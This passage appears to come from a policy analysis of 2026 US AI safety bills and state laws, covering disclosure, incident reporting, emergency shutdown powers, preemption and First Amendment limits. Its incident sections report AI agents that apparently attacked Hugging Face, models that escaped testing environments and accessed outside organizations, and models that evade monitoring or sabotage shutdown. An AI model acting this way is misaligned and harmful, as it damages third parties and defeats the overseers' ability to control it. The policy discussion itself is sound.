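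This would reveal less about catastrophic risk than it appears to. Outsiders can already run public benchmarks on a released model. The most revealing results usually come from a company's private attempts to get dangerous behavior out of a model, and the bill does not clearly require those. A developer could comply with a long document that covered medical advice and lending thoroughly but contained little about whether the model could plan an attack.

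The bill handles secrecy differently from the FRONTIER Act. Companies could redact information to protect security, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal law, but the bill does not list trade secrets as a reason for redaction. However, companies could redact the documents they submit to the FTC as well as those they publish, and the bill does not require them to send the agency a complete copy. The rules would have to specify how much the FTC could see.

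A larger gap is that the bill exempts "fully open-source" models without defining the term. The exemption spares volunteer projects from paperwork, but it could also excuse a large company that releases a powerful model's weights, which no one can take back once they are public.

Compliance should take little extra work for developers that already publish system cards, because a system card with the required contents could satisfy the law. The FTC would host the information in one place in machine-readable form, so researchers would no longer have to collect it company by company. A firm that built its product on another company's compliant model would link to that company's disclosure and describe only its own significant changes. New and small businesses would get a three-month grace period. The FTC would enforce the rules with its existing penalties, after giving a company at least 14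 days' notice that the law covers it.

The FTC would also enforce a more recent Senate transparency bill. Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, reported on September 24 that Chris Coons, Katie Britt, Brian Schatz and James Lankford were introducing the bill, which would set disclosure duties for certain AI companies. Britt and Lankford are Republicans, so the idea has some support in both parties and both chambers.

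### Incident reports

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), from Representative Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas), would require developers to report incidents to the Commerce Department but would not restrict launches. Its text, dated June 23, 2026, directs the department to set capability or other thresholds and to designate the developers and models that meet them.

A developer would have to file a report within seven days of discovering dangerous activity and could supplement it later, according to Moran's announcement in the Gladewater Mirror. For the most serious incidents, the department would have to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs within 48 hours. Reportable events include theft of model weights and attempts by a model to evade oversight or resist shutdown. Some capabilities are also reportable, such as the ability to help attack critical infrastructure or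 to speed up the development of more powerful AI without human help.

Because companies would have to report certain capabilities, the bill could sometimes require disclosure before launch. A company that found such a capability during internal testing would have seven days to report it, whether or not it had set a release date. But this would work only if Commerce wrote thresholds that an unreleased model could meet. If the department designated models one at a time after release, the bill would give no warning before launch.

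A seven-day reporting deadline would not have required OpenAI to disclose the July attack on Hugging Face any sooner than it did. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the attack ran from July 11 to 13, and on July 20 the company found that its own agents had probably carried it out. It disclosed this on July 21, six days before a deadline counted from July 20 would have expired. Most of the delay was in detection, which a reporting deadline does not shorten. The 48-hour rule might have made more difference, because a duty to notify congressional leaders would not depend on what OpenAI chose to make public.

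The bill's effect is less clear in Anthropic's case. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the company later warned that its models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorized access to outside organizations. The July 30 disclosure concerned evaluations dating back to April. Moran's bill would have produced a report to the government about three months sooner if Anthropic had known about a breach in April, but it would have changed little if the company discovered the breaches only in July. A reporting law therefore works much better when it also requires companies to monitor their agents and keep records of when staff first noticed a problem.

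### Power to stop a model

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would require incident reports and also allow emergency orders. Companies would have 15 days to report a covered incident to the Department of Homeland Security and could pay up to $20 million a day for defying an order, Broadband Breakfast reported. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists events that could trigger an order, including a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from monitoring, or causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage through unintended conduct.

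Any order would have to be proportionate. The department might first tell a company to disable one capability or reduce the system's computing power, and only later to shut the system down. The company would carry out the order, and officials could not shut the system down directly. Because the bill covers systems already offered to outside users, it would not stop a first launch.

Three senators negotiating a bill on the most advanced AI models are considering letting the government block the release of certain models it judges unsafe. They are John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report based mainly on unnamed Senate aides and other people close to the negotiations. A company could challenge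 a decision to block its model in federal court. Developers would also have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. By mid-September, the negotiators had published no text and were still arguing over who would run the safety tests and how much power the government would hold.

Anthropic's draft would require the government to go to a judge first. CNA reported in October that the government would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk, with the same minimum casualties and damage as in the FRONTIER Act. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Chemical and nuclear weapons are not included. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

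The draft is more demanding on disclosure. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that developers would have to publish safety plans and reports on new models, report major incidents and protect whistleblowers. The policy framework behind the draft would cover companies that train very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or annual AI research spending above $1 billion. A laboratory with no sales would be covered if it spent that much on research, whereas the FRONTIER Act would leave it in the bottom tier.

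Beyer, Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and had a discussion draft by early December. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the bill would require safety frameworks, incident reports and greater transparency, with civil penalties for violations. Jacobs described the emergency power as targeted at models that pose "a serious and immediate danger." Beyer and Jacobs had sponsored the FTC transparency bill in March. Eight months later, after the summer's incidents, they were backing government standards, government evaluators and a power to block models.

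### The proposals compared

A dash marks a point that published accounts leave unclear.

| Proposal | Who is covered | What is disclosed, and to whom | When | Who can stop a launch | State law | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | Developers of models that Commerce rules define | Model access, training, test and deployment information, to the NSA | Before release or a major modification; 30 days, extendable to 60 | NSA, through its recommendations, unless the government misses the deadline | — | Introduced November 10, 2026; two House committees |
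| AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations | Code, data and weights on request, to the Energy Department | Before deployment | No one, if the developer takes part | — | Introduced September 2025; Senate Commerce Committee |
| MONITOR Act | Developers of advanced models | Evidence for approval, to a new Commerce regulator | Before release | The regulator | Stronger laws survive | New in early December 2026 |
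| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (H.R. 8094) | Providers of models that meet any of four tests | Data, risks, benchmark results and computing power, to the public and the FTC | Before commercial deployment, then updated | No one | No clause displacing it | Introduced March 26, 2026; House Energy and Commerce Committee |
| Coons–Britt–Schatz–Lankford bill | Certain AI companies | — | — | — | — | Announced September 24, 2026 |
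| AI Incident Reporting Act | Developers that Commerce designates | Incidents and dangerous capabilities, to Commerce | Within 7 days of discovery | No one | — | Introduced; text dated June 23, 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Operators above $100 million in training cost and $500 million in revenue | Incidents, to Homeland Security | Within 15 days | No one; Homeland Security can restrict a system in use | — | Introduced July 23, 2026; House Homeland Security Committee |
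| Senate negotiators' draft | Developers of the most advanced models | Test results; recipient undecided | — | The government, subject to court challenge | Overrides state AI laws | No text by mid-September 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft | The largest developers | Plans and model reports, to the public; incidents, to Commerce | Imminent risks within 72 hours of an assessment | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Overrides some laws | Private draft, October 2026 |
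| SAFE AI Act | Frontier developers | Frameworks, incidents and model access, including to government evaluators | Before internal and external deployment | Commerce Secretary | Stronger laws survive | Discussion draft, early December 2026 |

The proposals that require the most public information are generally not the ones that give officials the most power. H.R. 8094 would make information about training data and computing public but would not let officials stop anything. The American AI Security Act would give the NSA access to almost everything but might make nothing public. The FRONTIER and SAFE bills more or less try to combine public disclosure with government power.

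### For and against mandatory review

Gottheimer argues that cooperation with the government should be mandatory because the companies that volunteer tend to be those that need it least. In his office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), he credits Anthropic with working with the government on its Mythos model but warns that other developers may not do the same. He was responding to the president's June 2 order, which lets each company decide whether to cooperate. Gottheimer told an audience in November that private testers can help but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. The point about clearances is strong for weapons, since people who know what would most help an attacker often cannot share it with a company or an outside auditor.

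Critics reply that nobody yet knows how to tell whether a frontier model is safe. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues that testers can learn a lot about a model without knowing when they have tested enough, and that licensing private verifiers would build the missing science faster than government testing would. This objection is serious for any law that requires an official to say yes or no within 30 days. It is weaker against disclosure, because a company can report an imperfect test as long as it describes the test's limits. It hardly applies to the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which treats testing partly as research.

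OpenAI's proposals face the same shortage of methods. On September 9, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters. Its earlier blueprint for a federal framework included evaluations for severe risks, comparable transparency reports, outside audits and a safety condition on sales to the government. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that these requirements depend on methods and documents that do not exist yet. Congress would therefore have to fund the standards first or accept early reports that are hard to compare.

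Some opponents would require only disclosure. *Be It Enacted*, a 2025 essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, proposes that the largest developers tell the public how they evaluate and reduce frontier risks, while courts handle actual harm under existing liability law. It would also bar certain kinds of state AI law for three years. It argues that the country does not yet understand AI well enough to regulate how companies develop it. That restraint is sensible for ordinary harms, but liability is a poor answer to catastrophic risk because courts act after the damage is done and the company may not be able to pay for it.

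The other drawback is that a review of up to 60 days delays defensive uses, such as finding software flaws before criminals do, as well as dangerous ones. Gottheimer says his aim is not to stop AI or stifle innovation, and the automatic release at the deadline supports that claim. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how often reviewers would find something the company had missed or concealed, and there is little public evidence on that.

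Developers now support more regulation than they used to, but that does not mean they endorse NSA review. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged slower development on September 12, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him. Yet Anthropic's own bill would keep the power to halt a model narrow, which is understandable after the forced suspension of its models in June.

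President Trump rejected the developers' calls two days after Amodei's essay. He called the idea that AI would destroy the world a hoax and asked when industry leaders had ever sought rules that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy." The question is fair. The executives may sincerely fear the technology, or they may expect mild rules that they can afford more easily than their rivals can. Anthropic's proposed duties fall mainly on companies like itself, which fits sincere fear, but the halting power it proposes is narrow, which fits an expectation of mild rules.

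His opposition matters more than his reasons, because a mandatory review bill would need his signature or enough votes to override him.

### What can pass before January 2027

This Congress ends on January 3, 2027. The House had only the week of September 14 to act before leaving for most of the autumn to campaign in the midterms. Speaker Mike Johnson controls the House schedule until the new Congress begins. WLRN paraphrased him as saying on September 13 that AI legislation "can't be rushed."

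Lieu wants Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress, but the bill was still in committee in late November. The American AI Security Act had just been introduced, and the SAFE AI Act was still a draft. The most likely route for any of them would be an amendment to a bill that Congress has to finish anyway. According to Lau and colleagues, lawmakers are trying to use the year-end defense bill to tighten controls on chip exports. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) also names chip exports as the AI subject on which the lame-duck session may act. Neither source identifies a disclosure mandate as likely to pass.

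The president could also block a bill by leaving it unsigned at the end of the session. He has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill, and an unsigned bill dies if Congress has adjourned by then. This could happen to any bill that reaches him after about December 22, and Congress would have no chance to override him.

Every unfinished bill lapses on January 3, however many sponsors it has. The Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have created an AI Safety Review Office and prohibited the deployment of risky models, lapsed this way. Its sponsors proposed it on December 19, 2024, about two weeks before that Congress ended, and AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) now lists it as defunct. Sponsors can reintroduce the text of a lapsed bill, but it gets a new number and starts again in committee.

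The new Congress will be friendlier to a mandate. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. They would still need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so they would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators if every member votes and no Democrat defects. The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which House members launched on November 19, had seven Republicans among its 26 founders. That number is notable given the White House's position, but it is far below the 31 needed for an override.

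Public pressure may help. An exit poll found that 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But the question combined the two issues, and a voter angry about a local data center may have no view on system cards. Arnold and Amdur (2026) argue in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid* that Congress, rather than the states, should respond because AI is central to national security and foreign relations.

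Democrats also have not agreed on who will write the bill. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, has not ruled out a select panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions. Gottheimer wants to start with national security and critical infrastructure, where he thinks the House could pass legislation early and find partners in the Senate.

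## Congress's power over AI developers and over state disclosure laws

Congress has only the powers the Constitution lists, so the disclosure duties in any of these bills need a constitutional basis. The main one is the power to regulate commerce with foreign nations and among the states. Developers could also challenge the details of a law, and states could object to having their own laws overridden.

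### Commerce across state lines and inside the company

Congress can clearly regulate the sale of access to a model across state lines, as when a customer in Ohio pays a California company for answers computed in Texas. It can also regulate what the seller must disclose about the product. The text of the FRONTIER Act before the U.S. House of Representatives limits its definition of a model to those that a company makes available or uses "in interstate or foreign commerce."

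Congress's power is harder to justify for a model that only the company's own staff use, and the FRONTIER Act's quarterly risk summaries and emergency orders would both apply to such models. The closest precedent is *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), in which the Supreme Court let Congress ban marijuana that Californians grew at home for their own medical use. The Court asked whether the whole class of activity, rather than one patient's plants, could affect the interstate market. It also accepted that exempting home growers would weaken the wider ban.

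Both arguments apply more strongly to frontier models. Training one is expensive and requires imported chips, and companies use internal models to build the products they sell. A company could also start selling an internal model the next day, so exempting internal models would leave a gap in the regulation of the commercial market.

A reporting duty that applies only to companies that have started training a frontier model regulates something they chose to do. This distinguishes it from the requirement to buy health insurance in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), which a developer would probably cite. Five justices agreed there that the commerce power reaches existing activity and does not let Congress force people into a market, though the Court upheld the requirement as a tax. The developer's better argument is that the Court has refused to let Congress regulate noneconomic conduct, such as carrying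 a gun near a school, by adding up its economic effects. The FRONTIER Act has no section of findings on how internal use affects interstate markets. Congress does not need one, but adding it would take little effort and would help in court.

### How much Congress must decide itself

Congress may let an agency fill in the details of a law if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has not struck down a federal statute for breaking this nondelegation rule since 1935. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it upheld, 6–3, a system in which the Federal Communications Commission sets the charges that fund telephone and internet subsidies. The statute sets no dollar limit, but the Court found it enough that Congress had described the services to support and told the agency to raise a "sufficient" amount.

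The FRONTIER Act's thresholds should easily pass this test. Congress would set the first numbers, and the Under Secretary, after considering training efficiency, costs and inflation, could raise them to whatever level best covered the models that present catastrophic risk and excluded the others. The same instructions could also guide a power to lower the thresholds, so the Constitution does not explain why the bill allows only increases. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recounts that critics of SB 1047, an earlier California bill, feared that a threshold the state could not update might come to cover routine models and also miss dangerous ones.

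Representative Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act depends more on delegation because it leaves the Commerce Department to set the thresholds and designate the developers. To be safe, such a bill should name the dangers the thresholds are meant to track.

The major questions doctrine limits what an agency can do with a vague grant of power. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency needed clear authorization from Congress to make electricity producers shift from coal to cleaner sources. A court would probably reject a ban on launches without the Under Secretary's approval if she based it on her power to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, since the FRONTIER Act doesn't mention licensing and Congress is considering it in a separate bill. The act's emergency orders are much safer from this kind of challenge because the text specifies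 who can issue them, on what finding and for how long.

Under *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. They interpret it themselves, unless Congress has given the agency authority to define a term. The FRONTIER Act gives the Under Secretary that authority for "substantial modification" by ordering the Under Secretary to write criteria within 180 days. It gives no such authority for "imminent catastrophic risk," so if the Secretary halted a model on a broad reading of that phrase, a judge might adopt a narrower one. Congress should therefore put the main powers and definitions in the statute and specify which terms the agency may refine.

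### Trade secrets

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data in order to register its pesticides. Whether disclosing the data was a taking depended on what the law had promised when the company submitted them:

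- Before October 1972, the law promised no confidentiality, so disclosure was generally not a taking.
- From then until September 1978, it protected data that the company had marked as trade secrets, so disclosing them could be a taking.
- After that, it warned companies that the agency might disclose health and safety data. A company that still chose to register a pesticide had accepted the condition.

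Even where there was a taking, the usual remedy was compensation and not an order blocking the disclosure.

Confidential reporting is fairly safe because a secret keeps its value as long as competitors cannot see it. The FRONTIER Act lets developers redact trade secrets from public reports and give the Under Secretary the full version. But its exemption from the Freedom of Information Act, the federal public-records law, covers only the licensed auditors' work. Unredacted launch reports and incident reports would depend on the general exemption for confidential business information. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive the incident reports and the auditors' reports, and the federal exemption does not bind state records offices. The bill should extend its exemption to launch and incident reports and require participating states to keep what they receive confidential.

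Compulsory publication is more vulnerable to a takings claim. Advance notice helps the government, but in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) the Court said that Monsanto had given up its data in exchange for a license to sell dangerous chemicals. It said that selling raisins, the business in *Horne*, was not a special benefit that the government could trade for property. A frontier model that could help someone build a weapon looks more like the chemicals than the raisins. But a law that only requires disclosure gives the developer nothing in return, so a licensing law may be easier to defend.

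A disclosure law's legal risk also depends on what it makes companies publish. A federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law in 2002 because it could have led to the publication of cigarette companies' ingredient lists. Training methods and data sources are similar to those lists, but a finding that a model can help plan a cyberattack is not. H.R. 8094, the FTC transparency bill, is more open to challenge than the FRONTIER Act because it requires public summaries of training data and does not list trade secrets as a reason for redaction.

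xAI has already made this kind of claim against a California law on training data, AB 2013. According to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime." But AB 2013 asks for high-level summaries, which reveal much less than a full ingredient list.

### Inspections without a warrant

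Bills that give officials access to models must also satisfy the Fourth Amendment, which protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. A Los Angeles ordinance let police inspect hotel guest registers on demand and arrest owners on the spot if they refused. The Supreme Court struck it down in *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) because owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they were punished for refusing it.

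The Hawley–Blumenthal bill could have this problem, since it backs its demands for code, data and model weights with large daily fines. If the fines started when a company refused, the company would risk ruin by asking a court whether the demand was lawful. The government might argue that frontier AI is a "closely regulated" industry, where inspectors need no warrant, but courts are unlikely to agree. In *Patel*, the Court identified only four such industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards. Congress has hardly begun to regulate frontier AI.

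The FRONTIER Act is safer, perhaps unintentionally. Officials may ask for the licensed auditors' unredacted reports, but the bill does not list refusal among the offenses that carry daily fines. The attorney general would have to seek an injunction, which would give the company a hearing first. Denying the auditors access does carry fines. That could raise the same issue even though the auditors are private, because the Court has treated searches by private companies as government searches when federal rules encouraged them.

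Every bill could fix this by letting a developer contest a demand before a judge, except in emergencies. The delay would matter little if officials made the demand weeks before a launch.

### What the states require

Three states have already imposed much of what the federal bills propose. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three states' definitions, requirements and enforcement as nearly identical.

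California's law, SB 53, uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as the FRONTIER Act. A developer must publish a report on each new frontier model by the day it deploys the model. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee says developers must explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. The law does not set a level of safety they must meet. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

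The laws differ mainly in timing and in how outsiders or employees can check a company's claims. The table combines Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) with details from the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* and Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | In force since January 1, 2026 | Main duties from January 1, 2027 | Enacted mid-2026; audits from 2028 |
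| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Required |
| Compulsory independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes, with monthly updates to the employee |
| Local AI rules | Displaced | Not addressed | Displaced |

New York is also setting up what Engadget calls the first state-run program for testing AI models. More than 80 scientists will take part through a center at Binghamton University, using computers from a $500 million public-private partnership. The center can study only what companies make public, so it cannot examine a model before release. It can check companies' published claims about released models, and neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires anyone to make such checks.

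### The first year under SB 53

The best-known allegation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law with its February 2026 release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The group argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release (Fortune, 2026). The group's founder called the alleged violation embarrassing because the law mostly asks companies to adopt a plan of their choice and be honest about it. The California attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing state law. No public enforcement action over the release appears to have followed.

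One benefit of the law in this case was that outsiders could compare a launch with a written promise and complain to an official with power to act. The case also shows that a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less or writing vaguely.

The public knows little about incident reporting. The reports are exempt from California's public-records law, although the state may share them with the federal government (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The July attack on Hugging Face may not have been reportable. As enacted, California's SB 53 covers loss of control of a model only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the law's other categories would not clearly fit. The FRONTIER Act drops the injury requirement, so on this point the federal bill is stronger than the state law it might displace. Fifteen states instead publicly demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Office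 of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

*Trust but Verify* (2026) treats SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy and calls it a critical first step. Singer, Bateman and colleagues, who wrote the paper, want California to strengthen independent evaluation, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates its own development. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) is harsher, objecting that enforcement would depend on press reports, tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

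So far the record mostly supports the critics on verification, since an outside group found the alleged violation. There is little evidence yet on whether disclosure has made models safer. California began to address the weakness in verification in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent AI audits, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

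### What the FRONTIER Act would displace

Federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from requiring AI developers to disclose information about catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits of how they manage those risks, or report incidents. States could still enforce general laws, protect children, regulate companies that use AI, and set terms for their own AI purchases. A federal minimum would instead let states add stricter duties, and Trahan's November summary moved toward that approach.

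The clause in the July text covers state laws that impose "new substantive obligations," but does not say whether "new" means adopted after the federal act or additional to it. SB 53 might survive under the first meaning but be preempted under the second. The sponsors seem to intend the second, at least for the June draft, which Roll Call reported would have "federalized" the California, New York and Illinois laws. That draft did not distinguish between federalizing state laws and preempting them.

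The clause's timing is a bigger problem, because it has no delayed start and would apply as soon as the president signed the bill. Large developers would then have up to a year to publish their federal frameworks. If the clause displaced SB 53, developers that must now follow a published framework in California could go months with no such duty. Congress could avoid this gap by displacing each state duty only when its federal replacement takes effect.

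The ban on state incident-reporting requirements also covers "an AI model" of any size, while the federal reporting duty covers only frontier developers. A state therefore could not require reports from a company with a small but dangerous biology model, and the federal government would not require them either.

In other respects the clause is narrower than its critics suggest. It does not mention retaliation against employees, so the whistleblower protections in California and Illinois would probably remain in force, partly making up for the lack of such protections in the federal bill. AB 2013, the training-data law, would probably remain in force too, except where it overlapped with reporting on catastrophic risk. Saxena reported that Trahan's office had expected the June draft to preempt AB 2013.

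If states objected that the FRONTIER Act violates the rule that Congress may not give them orders, they would probably lose. The Court applied that rule in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) when it struck down a federal ban on states authorizing sports betting. But under *Murphy*, Congress may displace state law when the federal law regulates private parties, and the FRONTIER Act would clearly do so.

### The December 2025 executive order

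President Trump tried to restrain state AI laws without waiting for Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, created a task force in the Justice Department to challenge them in court. It also required the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws by March 11, 2026 (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). The order does not override any state law, because a president can displace state law only with authority from the Constitution or Congress. Developers still have to comply with state laws until a court or Congress acts.

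Colorado's law was the only state law the order named. xAI sued on April 9 over the state's ban on "algorithmic discrimination," which would have required developers and users of AI systems to prevent biased decisions. Later that month the Justice Department moved to join the case. It argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional differences between groups while permitting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. The law firm Proskauer said this appeared to be the federal government's first attempt under the order to invalidate a state AI law.

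Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court ruled on a request to block it, according to the law firm Jenner & Block. The state then replaced the law. AI Law Wiki's *News DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026) reports that the new bill dropped mandatory bias audits and disclosures and moved the start date to January 2027. The administration therefore got much of what it wanted without a final ruling, which may encourage it to sue other states. In August the department supported xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026).

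Neither case is very relevant to SB 53. SB 53 concerns catastrophic risk and does not require companies to balance outcomes between racial groups, so the argument from the Colorado case does not apply. Even without an act of Congress, the government could argue that state AI laws burden interstate commerce. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), when it upheld a California law that affected pig farmers across the country. Apart from free-speech claims, the administration has a weak case unless Congress acts. No federal lawsuit against SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315 appears to have been filed.

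In October the Justice Department merged its AI task force into a new Super Intelligence Task Force, which took over its staff and open matters. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes the new group as focused mainly on misuse of AI by foreign states, criminals and fraudsters, though it will also coordinate the department's own civil lawsuits. It is unclear whether suing states remains a priority.

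### One national rule or state authority

One argument for a single national rule is that a catastrophe would not stop at a state border. The federal government also has the intelligence agencies and classified knowledge needed to judge many of the gravest risks. Separate state laws mean separate filings, deadlines and definitions, and more states may pass them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Some supporters of state laws also want federal rules. Newsom called for strong national rules when he signed the audit bills, and La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* notes that Anthropic backed SB 53 but said it would prefer federal regulation.

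Defenders of state authority reply that the existing laws hardly conflict. A company with $500 million in revenue can send similar reports to three states. MultiState reports that OpenAI has endorsed the state framework as the basis for a de facto national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism." Supporters of a single national rule can answer that the state laws may not stay similar, since Illinois has already added audits and New York's deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter than California's.

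The states argue that they acted while Congress did not. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the June draft would turn the floor for state legislation into a federal ceiling and stop states from addressing new harms. Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026) reports that in September, 26 attorneys general from both parties asked Congress for mandatory safety testing and uniform incident reports, but without preemption. Supporters of a national rule reply that state attorneys general could still enforce the federal duties. But the states could not write a better rule when the federal one proves inadequate, and the FRONTIER Act has no expiry date to make Congress reconsider.

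On disclosure, the states have the better argument. A report written for the strictest state can usually serve the others too, so stricter state rules add fairly little burden for large developers. They also produce evidence about what works. The exception is a state rule that would require publishing details the federal government wants kept secret. Congress could displace rules of that kind and leave other state disclosure rules in place.

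Uniformity matters much more for decisions to halt a model than for disclosure, because one state's order could affect customers everywhere. The FRONTIER Act would displace state disclosure and approval requirements, but its preemption clause does not clearly cover a state law that let an official suspend a dangerous model already in use. The Act's limit on other ways of restricting models for imminent catastrophic risk applies only to federal officials. A court might still find that a state suspension law conflicted with the federal system, but Congress could settle the question by adding a sentence to the Act.

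## The First Amendment and compelled safety disclosure

Developers can object that a federal or state disclosure rule violates the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. In *West Virginia v. Barnette* (1943), the Supreme Court held that public schools could not make children salute the flag. Companies can also claim the right not to speak, and it covers facts as well as beliefs. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Court struck down a North Carolina law that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors what share of past donations had reached the charities. An order to publish a model's test results is therefore compelled speech, even if the results are accurate and the company would have published them anyway.

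The government can sometimes require companies to disclose information without violating the First Amendment. For example, food companies have to list ingredients, and drug companies have to list side effects. Whether a requirement survives a challenge usually depends on which of several tests the court applies, and courts currently disagree about which one to use.

### The tests a court may apply

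Courts apply strict scrutiny by default to a law that tells someone what to say. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) states that the government must show that the law is "narrowly tailored to serve compelling state interests," and that few laws meet this standard.

Commercial speech, such as advertising, gets less protection. The usual test, an intermediate one, comes from *Central Hudson* (1980), in which the Supreme Court struck down New York's ban on electric utilities' advertisements encouraging people to use more power. The government needs a substantial interest, and the law must directly advance it without restricting or compelling more speech than necessary.

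The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but he did not mention that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let the state require him to say so. It reasoned that the Constitution protects commercial speech mainly because the information is useful to consumers, so an advertiser has little constitutional interest in withholding facts. A disclosure requirement passes this test if the disclosure is "purely factual and uncontroversial," reasonably related to a substantial government interest and not unduly burdensome.

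*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) made the lenient test harder to use. California had required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice about free or low-cost state services that included abortion. The Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer*, because the notice was not about the clinics' own services and abortion was "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic." The Court said it did not question the legality of long-accepted health and safety warnings or of uncontroversial factual disclosures about commercial products. A court might treat a report on an AI model's dangers as a safety warning, or it might find the subject too controversial.

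### Meat labels and conflict minerals

Two cases from the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., show how much the wording of a disclosure can matter. In *American Meat Institute v. USDA* (2014), meat companies challenged a rule requiring meat labels to state where the animal was born, raised and slaughtered. They argued that *Zauderer* applied only to disclosures that prevent deception. The full court disagreed and upheld the rule, holding that the government could also rely on consumers' interest in where their food came from, the long history of such labels and their usefulness during a disease outbreak.

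A year later, in *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC*, a divided panel of the same court struck down part of a rule on minerals that might have financed armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The rule required companies to investigate their sources and, in some cases, to state on their websites and in public filings that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free.'" The panel held that *Zauderer* covers only advertising and labels at the point of sale. It added that the phrase was controversial in any case, because it made a company imply that its products were morally tainted. The rest of the rule survived, including the duty to investigate and report on sources.

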